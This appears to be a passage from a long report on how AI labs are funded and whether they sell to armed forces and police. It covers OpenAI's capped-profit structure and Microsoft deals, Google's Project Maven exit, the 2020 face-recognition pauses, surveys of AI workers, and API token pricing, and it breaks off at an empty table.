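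Shaw's answer to the worry about dirty hands is reasonable, but it doesn't address Gladden's practical point. A gift can buy its donor respectability and silence, and a recipient that comes to rely on the donor may drift from its mission. Shaw also assumes that the money is the donor's to give. If it came from identifiable victims, they have a better claim to it than a mission or a soup kitchen does.

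The argument is even weaker when the recipient is also the seller. The missionary board did not cause Rockefeller's earlier conduct, although Gardner notes that profiting from a past wrong is arguably itself wrong. An arms maker that wants to fund a hospital has to supply the weapons first, so the good the hospital does must justify the sale itself. Whether it can depends partly on whether the hospital could have found the money elsewhere. The people who benefit are also rarely the people who were hurt. The beating of protesters in one country gives patients in another little right to treatment, much as the dying child has no right to the stranger's heart.

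Christensen imagines an exception in which Britain, after selling tear gas to the Hong Kong police, gave a large share of the profits to the city's democracy movement. Money would then have passed from an increasingly repressive government to its opponents. The protesters would still have been gassed, but they might not have felt insulted by the sale. Christensen leaves open whether any liberal democracy would ever do this.

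## From donations to capped investor returns, 2015 to 2019

OpenAI began as a lab funded by donations, so it had no need to sell anything to an army or a police force. Its founders included Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman, former technology chief of the payments company Stripe; the researcher Ilya Sutskever; and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Musk later sued OpenAI over its shift toward profit and lost because he had filed too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The dispute made many of the founders' emails and private notes public.

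### A billion dollars in pledges

OpenAI's founders wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The quote is from a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) explained that the founders chose a nonprofit to raise private money under strong commitments to the public good.

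OpenAI announced in *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) that its backers had committed $1 billion and that it expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Its named donors included Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, OpenAI wrote that it had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit entities, according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

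The figure of $1 billion came from Musk. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk emailed that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* give the sums that arrived while OpenAI was purely a nonprofit:

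| Year | Gifts received | Total spending | Share of spending that went on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | 59% |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | 51% |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | 26% |

Gifts from 2016 to 2020 came to $133.2 million, about 13 percent of the pledge. OpenAI (2025) reported the same total in a court filing. But *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) described the lab as having a $1 billion endowment. Musk gave about $38 million, including $12.7 million in office rent. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million at the start, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In November 2017 Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash and that people named on the website had given nothing, according to Brockman's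 notes of the conversation, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

### Why the founders wanted billions

Pay fell to a quarter of OpenAI's spending largely because computing became so expensive. Sutskever explained the change to Musk in a June 2017 email, published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). A large group of chips had once been useful mainly for running many experiments at the same time, so a university with fewer chips could still compete with Google on any single experiment. Engineers had since learned to split one experiment across hundreds of chips and run it up to 100 times faster. Sutskever estimated that the minimum number of chips a lab needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

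A month later Sutskever asked to increase OpenAI's graphics chips from 600 to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. The new chips would cost $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, which donors could have covered. But he expected the hardware bill to grow exponentially, and guessed that OpenAI could build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

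The founders gave up on donations before the money ran out, because they forecast that costs would rise. In November 2017 Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018, and noted that more money wouldn't speed up the work at that point. OpenAI raised a third of that sum. Brockman also recorded Musk's warning that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. In January 2018, after more fundraising, he reported that the people he had met had an appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. Costs did rise, if anything by more than the founders had forecast.

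### A for-profit, Tesla or a token sale

The founders discussed a for-profit company throughout the summer of 2017, and at one point considered creating it through a merger with the chip start-up Cerebras. In July Brockman sketched a plan in which OpenAI would be a research nonprofit until the end of the year, then a for-profit that also made hardware, and at some unknown date a "government project". In September Musk had a public benefit corporation registered. He wanted to own most of the shares, control the board initially and be chief executive.

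Sutskever and Brockman objected that these terms could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions and was why they hadn't resisted sooner. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, and Hoffman then covered salaries. The prospect of money had begun to influence the founders' judgement before OpenAI had any investors or customers.

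In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a public sale of newly created digital tokens. They hoped to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI maintains that Musk agreed at first. By 31 January he opposed the plan, writing that it would cause a "massive loss of credibility", and Brockman replied that the others had reached the same view.

Musk preferred to fund OpenAI through Tesla. In early February he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and called the idea exactly right. According to OpenAI, Tesla would have provided a $1 billion budget immediately. But the staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever and Brockman had already pointed out that it had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns. Musk left the board later that month. In December he told Sutskever and Brockman that even several hundred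 million dollars wouldn't be enough, and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Each side in the lawsuit quoted the passages that suited it. The court order quotes Brockman asking himself in September 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and writing in November that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI published the surrounding notes, in which Musk discusses moving from a nonprofit to some kind of company with a philanthropic purpose. Together, the documents support OpenAI's claim that Musk had accepted a for-profit in principle and that the talks failed over control, but they also show that at least one founder was thinking about his own wealth.

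### The 2018 charter

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a charter setting out how it would pursue its mission. OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to "diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders". It also said that its "primary fiduciary duty", its main obligation to act in another's interest, was to humanity.

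OpenAI also made a more demanding promise in the charter. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI itself would decide which projects qualified.

In its charter, OpenAI also committed to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The charter does not mention weapons, armies or police, so the board would have to decide whether a military sale broke this promise. The charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

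### How the capped-profit company worked

In March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (*OpenAI LP*, 2019). It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits. The nonprofit controlled the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners.

Investors bought a right to a share of future profits, up to a fixed multiple of the money they put in, but no right to run the company. For first-round investors the multiple was 100, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Every investor signed an agreement that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI later said that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions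 where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts.

The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, although Hoffman sat on the nonprofit's board. Fortune (2026) reported that Khosla's investment was twice as large as any other initial investment it had made.

OpenAI then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the for-profit, according to the court order. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. So investors were buying into work that donors had paid for. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had foreseen this problem in March 2018, when Altman described an earlier commercial plan to Microsoft. Scott wondered whether the big donors knew about the plan, and he couldn't imagine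 that they had funded an open effort so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### What the cap meant for a $10 million stake

A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, the example TechCrunch used at the time. The larger the share of the company that money had bought, the sooner the investor could reach the limit. Suppose OpenAI was worth $1 billion (an invented figure), so that $10 million bought 1 percent of the profits, and everyone else held a stake on the same terms.

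| Profits paid out over the company's life | 1 percent of them | Investor receives | Excess that goes to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5 million | $5 million, a loss of half the stake | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million, or 10 times the stake | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion, or 100 times the stake | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

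The size of the stake makes no difference to the point at which the cap takes effect. An investor who pays *I* when the company is worth *V* owns a fraction *I/V* of the profits. The cap takes effect when that fraction of the total payout *P* equals 100 times the investment:

(I/V) × P = 100 × I, so P = 100 × V

A company worth $1 billion when an investor buys in must therefore pay out $100 billion before the nonprofit gets anything from that investor's share, or $300 billion if it was worth $3 billion.

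The real threshold was of similar size. A witness for OpenAI testified that the partnership's overall cap was "north of $250 billion", and according to the court order, the partnership had to reach this figure before the nonprofit shared in the remaining returns. Microsoft's profit in its 2019 financial year was about $39 billion, so OpenAI would have had to pay out more than six times that amount first. OpenAI replied that AGI would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed to investors and staff. If OpenAI was right, nearly all the money would go to the nonprofit, but the nonprofit might get none if OpenAI became only a very successful software company.

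OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Altman put them in "single digits" by 2021, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, which also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. The court order confirms such an increase for one later Microsoft investment. At that rate, a cap doubles in about four years. A restructuring in 2025 abolished the caps.

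### Microsoft and "pre-AGI" technology

OpenAI had no commercial business when it first took money from investors. In the March 2019 announcement, it promised to focus on developing new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. Altman spoke more frankly in a public interview with the journalist Connie Loizos that May, saying that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no idea how it might make some. It had made investors a "soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return.

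By July OpenAI had a more conventional plan. Announcing a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", meaning models that fell short of AGI, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

Microsoft's investment was more than seven times what OpenAI received in gifts from 2016 to 2020. The investment was in cash, but SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that Altman expected to spend most of it on computing. Microsoft was to become OpenAI's only cloud provider, so much of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft's share of the profits was capped at $20 billion, or 20 times its stake, which the companies kept private at the time. Microsoft could also take a seat on the nonprofit's board,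 but had not done so.

Brockman told Kahn that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and wouldn't do so if it went against the mission. But the signed agreement gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not release that model openly. Three years earlier, OpenAI had told the tax authority that it would make its research freely available. Fortune (2026) compared the nonprofit's filings and found that it still described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in its filing for 2019.

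### Whether capped investors still reward speed

Critics worried that the new structure would leave OpenAI little different from any other AI start-up. Below the cap, an investor gains from each extra dollar of profit just as an ordinary shareholder does. The cap also limits the total return regardless of how long it takes, so investors who reach it sooner earn a higher annual rate. Making 100 times the stake in 20 years is a return of about 26 percent a year, while making it in ten is about 58 percent. Investors therefore have good reason to want a saleable model soon, even if the researchers would like longer to test it.

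The cap does make some gambles less attractive to investors. Suppose OpenAI could choose between a careful plan certain to pay out $100 billion and a reckless one with an even chance of paying out $1 trillion or nothing. An ordinary shareholder with 1 percent would expect $1 billion from the careful plan and $5 billion from the reckless one. The capped investor in the table would expect $1 billion from the careful plan and only $500 million from the reckless one, so would prefer the careful plan. But the nonprofit would get nothing from the careful plan and could expect $450 billion from the reckless one. The cap therefore shifts the financial incentive to gamble from the investors to the nonprofit that is meant to restrain them, and restraint depends heavily on the nonprofit's directors caring about more than its income.

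Supporters of the structure trust the nonprofit's control. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written against OpenAI's later restructuring, describes the design as a way to harness market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose. OpenAI's leaders have defended it mainly as a necessity. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In a 2022 draft reply to Musk, which OpenAI published, the writer said they had seen no alternative to the capped profit that would raise enough capital and still let them "give the AGI to humanity".

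Good evidence supports part of this defence. Gifts never exceeded $50 million a year, and the same wealthy people were keener to invest than to donate. But this does not show that OpenAI needed to cap investors' returns, which was a concession to its mission. An ordinary company or a public benefit corporation could also have sold shares, probably somewhat more easily, since neither has such a cap.

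### DeepMind's bargain with Google

DeepMind, the London lab that OpenAI's founders most feared, had already solved its funding problem by selling itself to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million or more. DeepMind's founders reportedly asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their work. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses.

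The sale gave DeepMind a parent company that could absorb very large losses. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, more than ten times OpenAI's spending that year, and didn't have to find outside customers to cover the loss. In return it gave up ownership. Neither company published the terms of the sale, so outsiders could not check what the military condition covered or how long it lasted. Google also did not reveal who sat on the ethics board. DeepMind's leaders later spent years seeking more independence, and in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

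A condition in a private contract protects the public only if one of the parties is willing to enforce it, and DeepMind's founders were now Google employees. But they had at least asked for an explicit limit on military work. Although a nonprofit kept formal control of OpenAI, neither OpenAI's charter nor its announcement of the Microsoft deal mentioned armed forces, and Microsoft was already selling to the US military.

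## Project Maven, face recognition and the first refusals, 2018 to 2021

DeepMind's founders reportedly negotiated a ban on military work, but it covered only their own lab. In September 2017 Google's cloud business agreed to help the US military analyse video from drones. Google is not a mission-bound lab, but its staff forced the first public test of whether a leading AI developer would refuse a military customer.

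### What Project Maven did with drone video

Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017) that the military had to adopt AI much faster to keep its lead over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Drones were recording more video than people could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped lead the project, described analysts staring at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time, according to AIwire (2017).

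Maven's engineers trained image-recognition models on drone footage. The models searched new footage and marked and labelled the objects they recognised, and an analyst decided what the objects meant. According to the Department of Defense, the project initially focused on 38 classes of object, chosen especially for the fight against Islamic State.

Early results were poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that special forces in Somalia found the first models so useless that they disconnected them. Later, during a raid, a model detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human watcher had missed, but more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong.

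Google supplied TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, and its engineers worked with the Air Force on detecting and tracking objects. According to Entrepreneur, Google called the work "non-offensive" and said the software only flagged images for people to review. Academics protested in an open letter that the work was a short step from drones that kill without human supervision. Under Lepora and Goodin's test of complicity, Google's contribution to a strike would depend on how close its labels were to the decision to fire, and the military controlled that.

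### A small contract with large prospects

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Internal emails in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) gave a figure of $15 million over 18 months, out of a total deal of $25–30 million. A Google sales executive added that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but it could equally be the Pentagon's budget for the whole project. The second reading is more likely because a later Department of Defense budget document listed $221 million for all of Maven in 2020.

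Maven brought in less than 0.01 percent of the roughly $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company had in 2018, so Google could not have argued that it needed the money. But the contract could have made Google a major military supplier. Google's sales staff described Maven as "directly related" to a much larger cloud computing contract, later known as JEDI and worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security clearance for government cloud work, which one executive called "priceless".

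Google worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that barred press releases without both sides' consent. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, warned colleagues by email that the media might accuse Google of "secretly building AI weapons". In the emails, she seemed mainly concerned with Google's image.

### The staff letter and the AI Principles

News of the contract came out in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter telling Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that they believed "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

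A week later Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons and anything else whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as technologies that gather or use information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

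It is unclear whether this wording would have ruled out Maven, because that depends on what counts as "directly". The main purpose of software that labels lorries is to sort video, even if the labels later help someone aim a missile. The surveillance promise was even vaguer, because governments disagree about which kinds of spying are acceptable, and Google would be the judge. When weighing possible uses, Google would also consider whether other suppliers offered similar technology, so its policy included a version of the replaceability argument. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

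### Who did the work after Google left

Maven continued after Google's contract ended. According to Kraus, the military kept using Google's algorithms, with another company maintaining them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, had told staff that the firm taking over would run some of the work on ordinary Google cloud computing. So Google gave up the custom work but still supplied the project with basic computing.

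Microsoft began a $30 million subcontract in 2019, and Amazon began a $20 million one in 2020, according to Data Center Dynamics. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for the military, had a $91.2 million Maven contract from September 2020 to November 2022. Palantir's software became the project's main platform.

The Pentagon therefore quickly found other willing suppliers, which supports the replaceability argument. But Amazon was already hosting some of Maven's work in 2017, and Microsoft was also involved early on, so both might have won more business even if Google had stayed. Jack Poulson, the former Google researcher who found the Microsoft and Amazon contracts, has questioned the common claim that Palantir took over from Google. In *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023), he points out that public records don't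 show what Amazon and Microsoft went on to do.

A refusal can also make a difference by causing delay. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not used in the strike, and a member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. If he is right, Google's refusal contributed to the deaths, and Google was not easily replaceable. Someone who defends military sales can't consistently claim both that refusing makes no difference and that it leads to deaths.

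His claim is hard to test. The Air Force's investigation found that confirmation bias contributed to the strike, because the crew had already decided that the car they were following belonged to a bomber. Better labels on cars and people might not have changed their minds. But it also found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, and software might have drawn attention to the child.

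### The case for selling to the Pentagon

Many people in business and government thought Google's decision was wrong. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended his company's bid for JEDI in October 2018. He argued that those who defend the United States needed Microsoft's support, and that working with the military would let Microsoft take part in the debate about using new technology responsibly (summarised in Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*). Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon, "this country is in trouble".

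Others argued that better software might save lives. The Star's opinion article *Google’s decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* (2018) called Google's exit a defeat for efforts to limit civilian casualties, since Maven could make drone strikes more accurate. But Kraus notes that a military that can find targets more efficiently may also strike more often, so the total effect on civilians is unclear.

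Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the argument from democracy in February 2019, after some of his staff objected to an army contract for augmented-reality headsets. He told CNN that Microsoft would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". The engineers who objected had no public mandate, and an army would be hard to run if it had to satisfy every supplier's conscience.

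But a company that declines a contract does not overrule the government, which can buy from someone else, as it did after Google left. Refusal approaches a veto only when no other supplier has a comparable product. Nadella's argument also depends on elected representatives and the public being able to examine what the military buys. Google and its partner, however, had agreed not to publicize Maven, and the public learned of Google's role from journalists. Smith's argument about influence is plausible but hard to check, because a supplier gives most of its advice in private.

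### Face recognition and the police

Less than a year and a half after Nadella's remark, Microsoft did withhold a technology from the police forces of elected governments. Face-recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for other photographs. Police typically search a database with a suspect's picture, and the software returns the faces whose similarity scores are above a chosen threshold. Columbia Journalism Review noted that Amazon had been pitching its version, Rekognition, to police forces and intelligence agencies.

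By 2020 researchers had shown that software that analyzes faces made more mistakes with some groups than with others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The products misidentified the sex of at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. A follow-up study in 2019 found a similar gap in Amazon's software. Amazon objected, correctly, that guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them.

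The American Civil Liberties Union ran a test closer to police work in 2018. It used Rekognition to compare every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that the test used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, and that police should set it much higher. The broadest evidence came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested 189 algorithms in 2019. Many produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones when comparing pairs of photographs, although some of the most accurate had much smaller gaps.

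Small error rates matter because police databases are large. If software wrongly matched one stranger in 100,000, to take a hypothetical rate, a search of a million photographs would turn up about ten innocent people. At ten times that rate, it would turn up about a hundred.

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, and large protests against police racism followed. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their decisions within four days in June.

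| Company | Decision in June 2020 | What it left open | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | It "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" | Systems built for a particular customer | In 2023 it won a £54.7 million British contract for a system that matches fingerprints and faces for police and immigration officers |
| Amazon | A "one-year moratorium on police use" of its face recognition | Use by groups that look for trafficked or missing children | Amazon extended the pause in 2021 until further notice |
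| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights" | Federal agencies and foreign police | In 2024 it also barred US police departments from using the OpenAI models it hosts for face recognition |

IBM had also told Congress that it opposed using any company's face recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. It said the British contract was consistent with this because the system was neither general-purpose nor a tool of mass surveillance. In January 2024, it became less clear whether Amazon was keeping to its pause, because a Justice Department list showed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. The list described the project as searching images for nudity, weapons and other identifying information. Rekognition can do this without comparing faces, so the project did not necessarily break Amazon's promise.

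Amazon and Microsoft asked Congress to regulate police face recognition but did not reject it in principle. Microsoft would sell it to police only once a law was in place. Better accuracy would address the complaint about wrongful matches, but not Pettit's objection to unchecked power, because even perfect software would let police follow anyone.

The refusals kept three well-known companies out of the police market for face recognition, but police already had other suppliers. In January 2020 Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software from such suppliers produced a false match. Clearview AI, which built its database by copying billions of photographs from the internet, kept selling to police. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used it for nearly a million searches.

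### What AI workers and students say they would do

Most respondents to a spring 2020 survey of people with AI skills at American AI companies felt generally positive or neutral about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, although Google's retreat had suggested that companies might have to refuse military work to keep their staff. Aiken and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people and received 160 responses. Of the respondents, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative, including 7 percent who felt extremely negative.

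The researchers also ran an experiment in which they randomly gave each respondent one of five descriptions of a Pentagon contract that their employer might bid on. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 percent were willing to work on the project, compared with 42 percent of the 19 who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. People given a battlefield project most often said they would avoid working on it if their employer bid. Across all the projects, the least popular responses were resigning, joining a public protest and speaking out publicly.

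The experiment is good evidence that AI workers distinguish between military uses, but the exact percentages are unreliable. Eight of 19 people were willing to work on the headsets, and with so few respondents the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 65 percent. The low response rate is a bigger problem, because the 96 percent who didn't reply may have felt differently about the military, even though the respondents matched the wider group in location and size of employer.

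A 2021 RAND survey of software engineers had 1,178 responses but a response rate of only 1.1 percent. Of those who responded, 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, although most accepted many other military uses. When CSET compared this survey with its own, it treated its own question about willingness to work on hypothetical projects as a measure of behaviour, although the answers were only stated intentions.

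In 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported a survey of machine-learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Of those invited, 524 responded, about 17 percent. Fifty-eight percent of respondents strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but they were much less opposed to work on military logistics. The higher response rate makes this survey somewhat more reliable than CSET's, but it covered researchers around the world, many of them at universities that would never bid for a weapons contract. The results show what the research community disapproves of, but not whether employees would obstruct their own company.

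*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six named factors that mattered to them in a job. Of the 114 who answered a question about their labour being used for military purposes, 47 percent had no concern, and only 12 percent were concerned enough to rule out any company with military contracts.

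The researchers then compared these answers with the companies each person had applied to. Among those who had applied to a company linked to a practice that concerned them, 55 percent said learning about it made them less likely to apply there. Others said they needed the money, that managers or legislators were responsible, or that someone else would take the job, which is the argument George's older chemist used in the 1970s.

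The researchers found only 12 final-year students and graduates whose concern about military work seemed to conflict with their applications, and six of them hadn't known about the companies' contracts. Some of the conflicts may not have been real, because people who chose the two milder expressions of concern had said only that they would avoid certain teams, so they could apply to Google without contradicting themselves. Respondents were also volunteers, and many feared unemployment, so the study can't show how established researchers with several job offers would behave.

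None of these surveys followed people to see what they did when their employer signed a military contract. The Maven protest gives some idea, since thousands signed the letter but only about a dozen resigned. Signing was enough to change Google's policy in 2018, but in 2026 Google went ahead with a new Pentagon deal after about a thousand employees signed a letter against it. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining power and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise.

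## Licences, pay-per-use access and subscriptions, 2020 to 2024

Google and Microsoft could turn down military or police work because they had many other customers. OpenAI had no customers until June 2020, when it began offering access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Less than a year earlier, it had concluded that building a product would change its focus.

### The 2020 API

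OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 through an API that took text and returned a continuation. The service started as a free two-month trial for selected users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 rather than publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The model was also so large that few organisations could have run it. Finally, OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but it could not recall a model it had published.

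Before a developer's application went live, OpenAI asked who would use it and how the developer would prevent misuse. It was most wary of applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt, and it cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. This gave OpenAI more control over its customers than most software companies have. But by September it had received tens of thousands of requests for access, and each one it delayed or refused could mean lost income.

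### What Microsoft licensed

That month, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) announced the deal without the word "exclusive" and told developers that their access would not change. A Microsoft spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company now had "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Other firms could buy the model's answers through the API, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but only Microsoft could build the model itself into its products.

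A licence brings in money early because the licensee already has the data centres, sales staff and customers that a research lab would need years to acquire. But the lab gives up much of its control over use, since the licensee chooses its own customers. The Intercept reported in 2024 that Microsoft had suggested to the US Department of Defense in October 2023 that DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could help build battlefield software. OpenAI's own policy still banned military use at the time, and OpenAI said it had played no part in the pitch.

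A licensee can also become a stronger rival. Under terms agreed in October 2025, Microsoft kept access to many of OpenAI's research methods and could use what it learned to develop its own AGI (Fortune, 2025).

### The revenue share and the AGI clause

Microsoft also receives 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. A lab that is losing money would owe nothing under a profit share, but it owes a revenue share on every sale. At 20 percent, $4 of a $20 subscription goes to Microsoft before OpenAI pays for any computing. Microsoft used to pay OpenAI a revenue share too, but OpenAI announced in April 2026 that this would end. OpenAI's payments will continue through 2030, up to a cap. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts the cap at $38 billion, which is 20 percent of $190 billion in revenue.

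Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology originally excluded AGI. The companies' 2019 contract, which became public at Musk's trial, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the lab had built AGI. The exclusion was meant to stop an investor from owning the rights to technology that OpenAI had promised to all of humanity.

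The definition of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Microsoft would lose its rights only once the technology could pay those investors in full, so this financial test protected them better than it protected the public.

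In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. This took the final decision away from the two companies, which both had money at stake, but the arrangement lasted only six months. In February 2026 OpenAI said that Microsoft's exclusive licence was unchanged. In April the licence became non-exclusive, with an end date of 2032, and OpenAI's payments became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies.

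### Paying by the token

API customers pay for each token the model reads or writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Written tokens cost more because the model can read a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token at a time. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million tokens read (input) and $20 per million written (output):

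bill = (input tokens × $4 + output tokens × $20) ÷ 1,000,000

A 3,000-word contract is about 4,000 tokens, and a 300-word summary is about 400. The customer would pay 1.6 cents for the model to read the contract and 0.8 cents for it to write the summary, a total of 2.4 cents.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session in which an agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. Customers who run the agent on Anthropic's servers pay 8 cents an hour on top of the token charges. They can have Anthropic store text that the model will need again, which Opus 5.5 rereads at 5 percent of the usual price. The table applies Opus 5.5 prices to Anthropic's example.

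| Item | Nothing stored | 40,000 tokens reread from storage |
|---|---|---|
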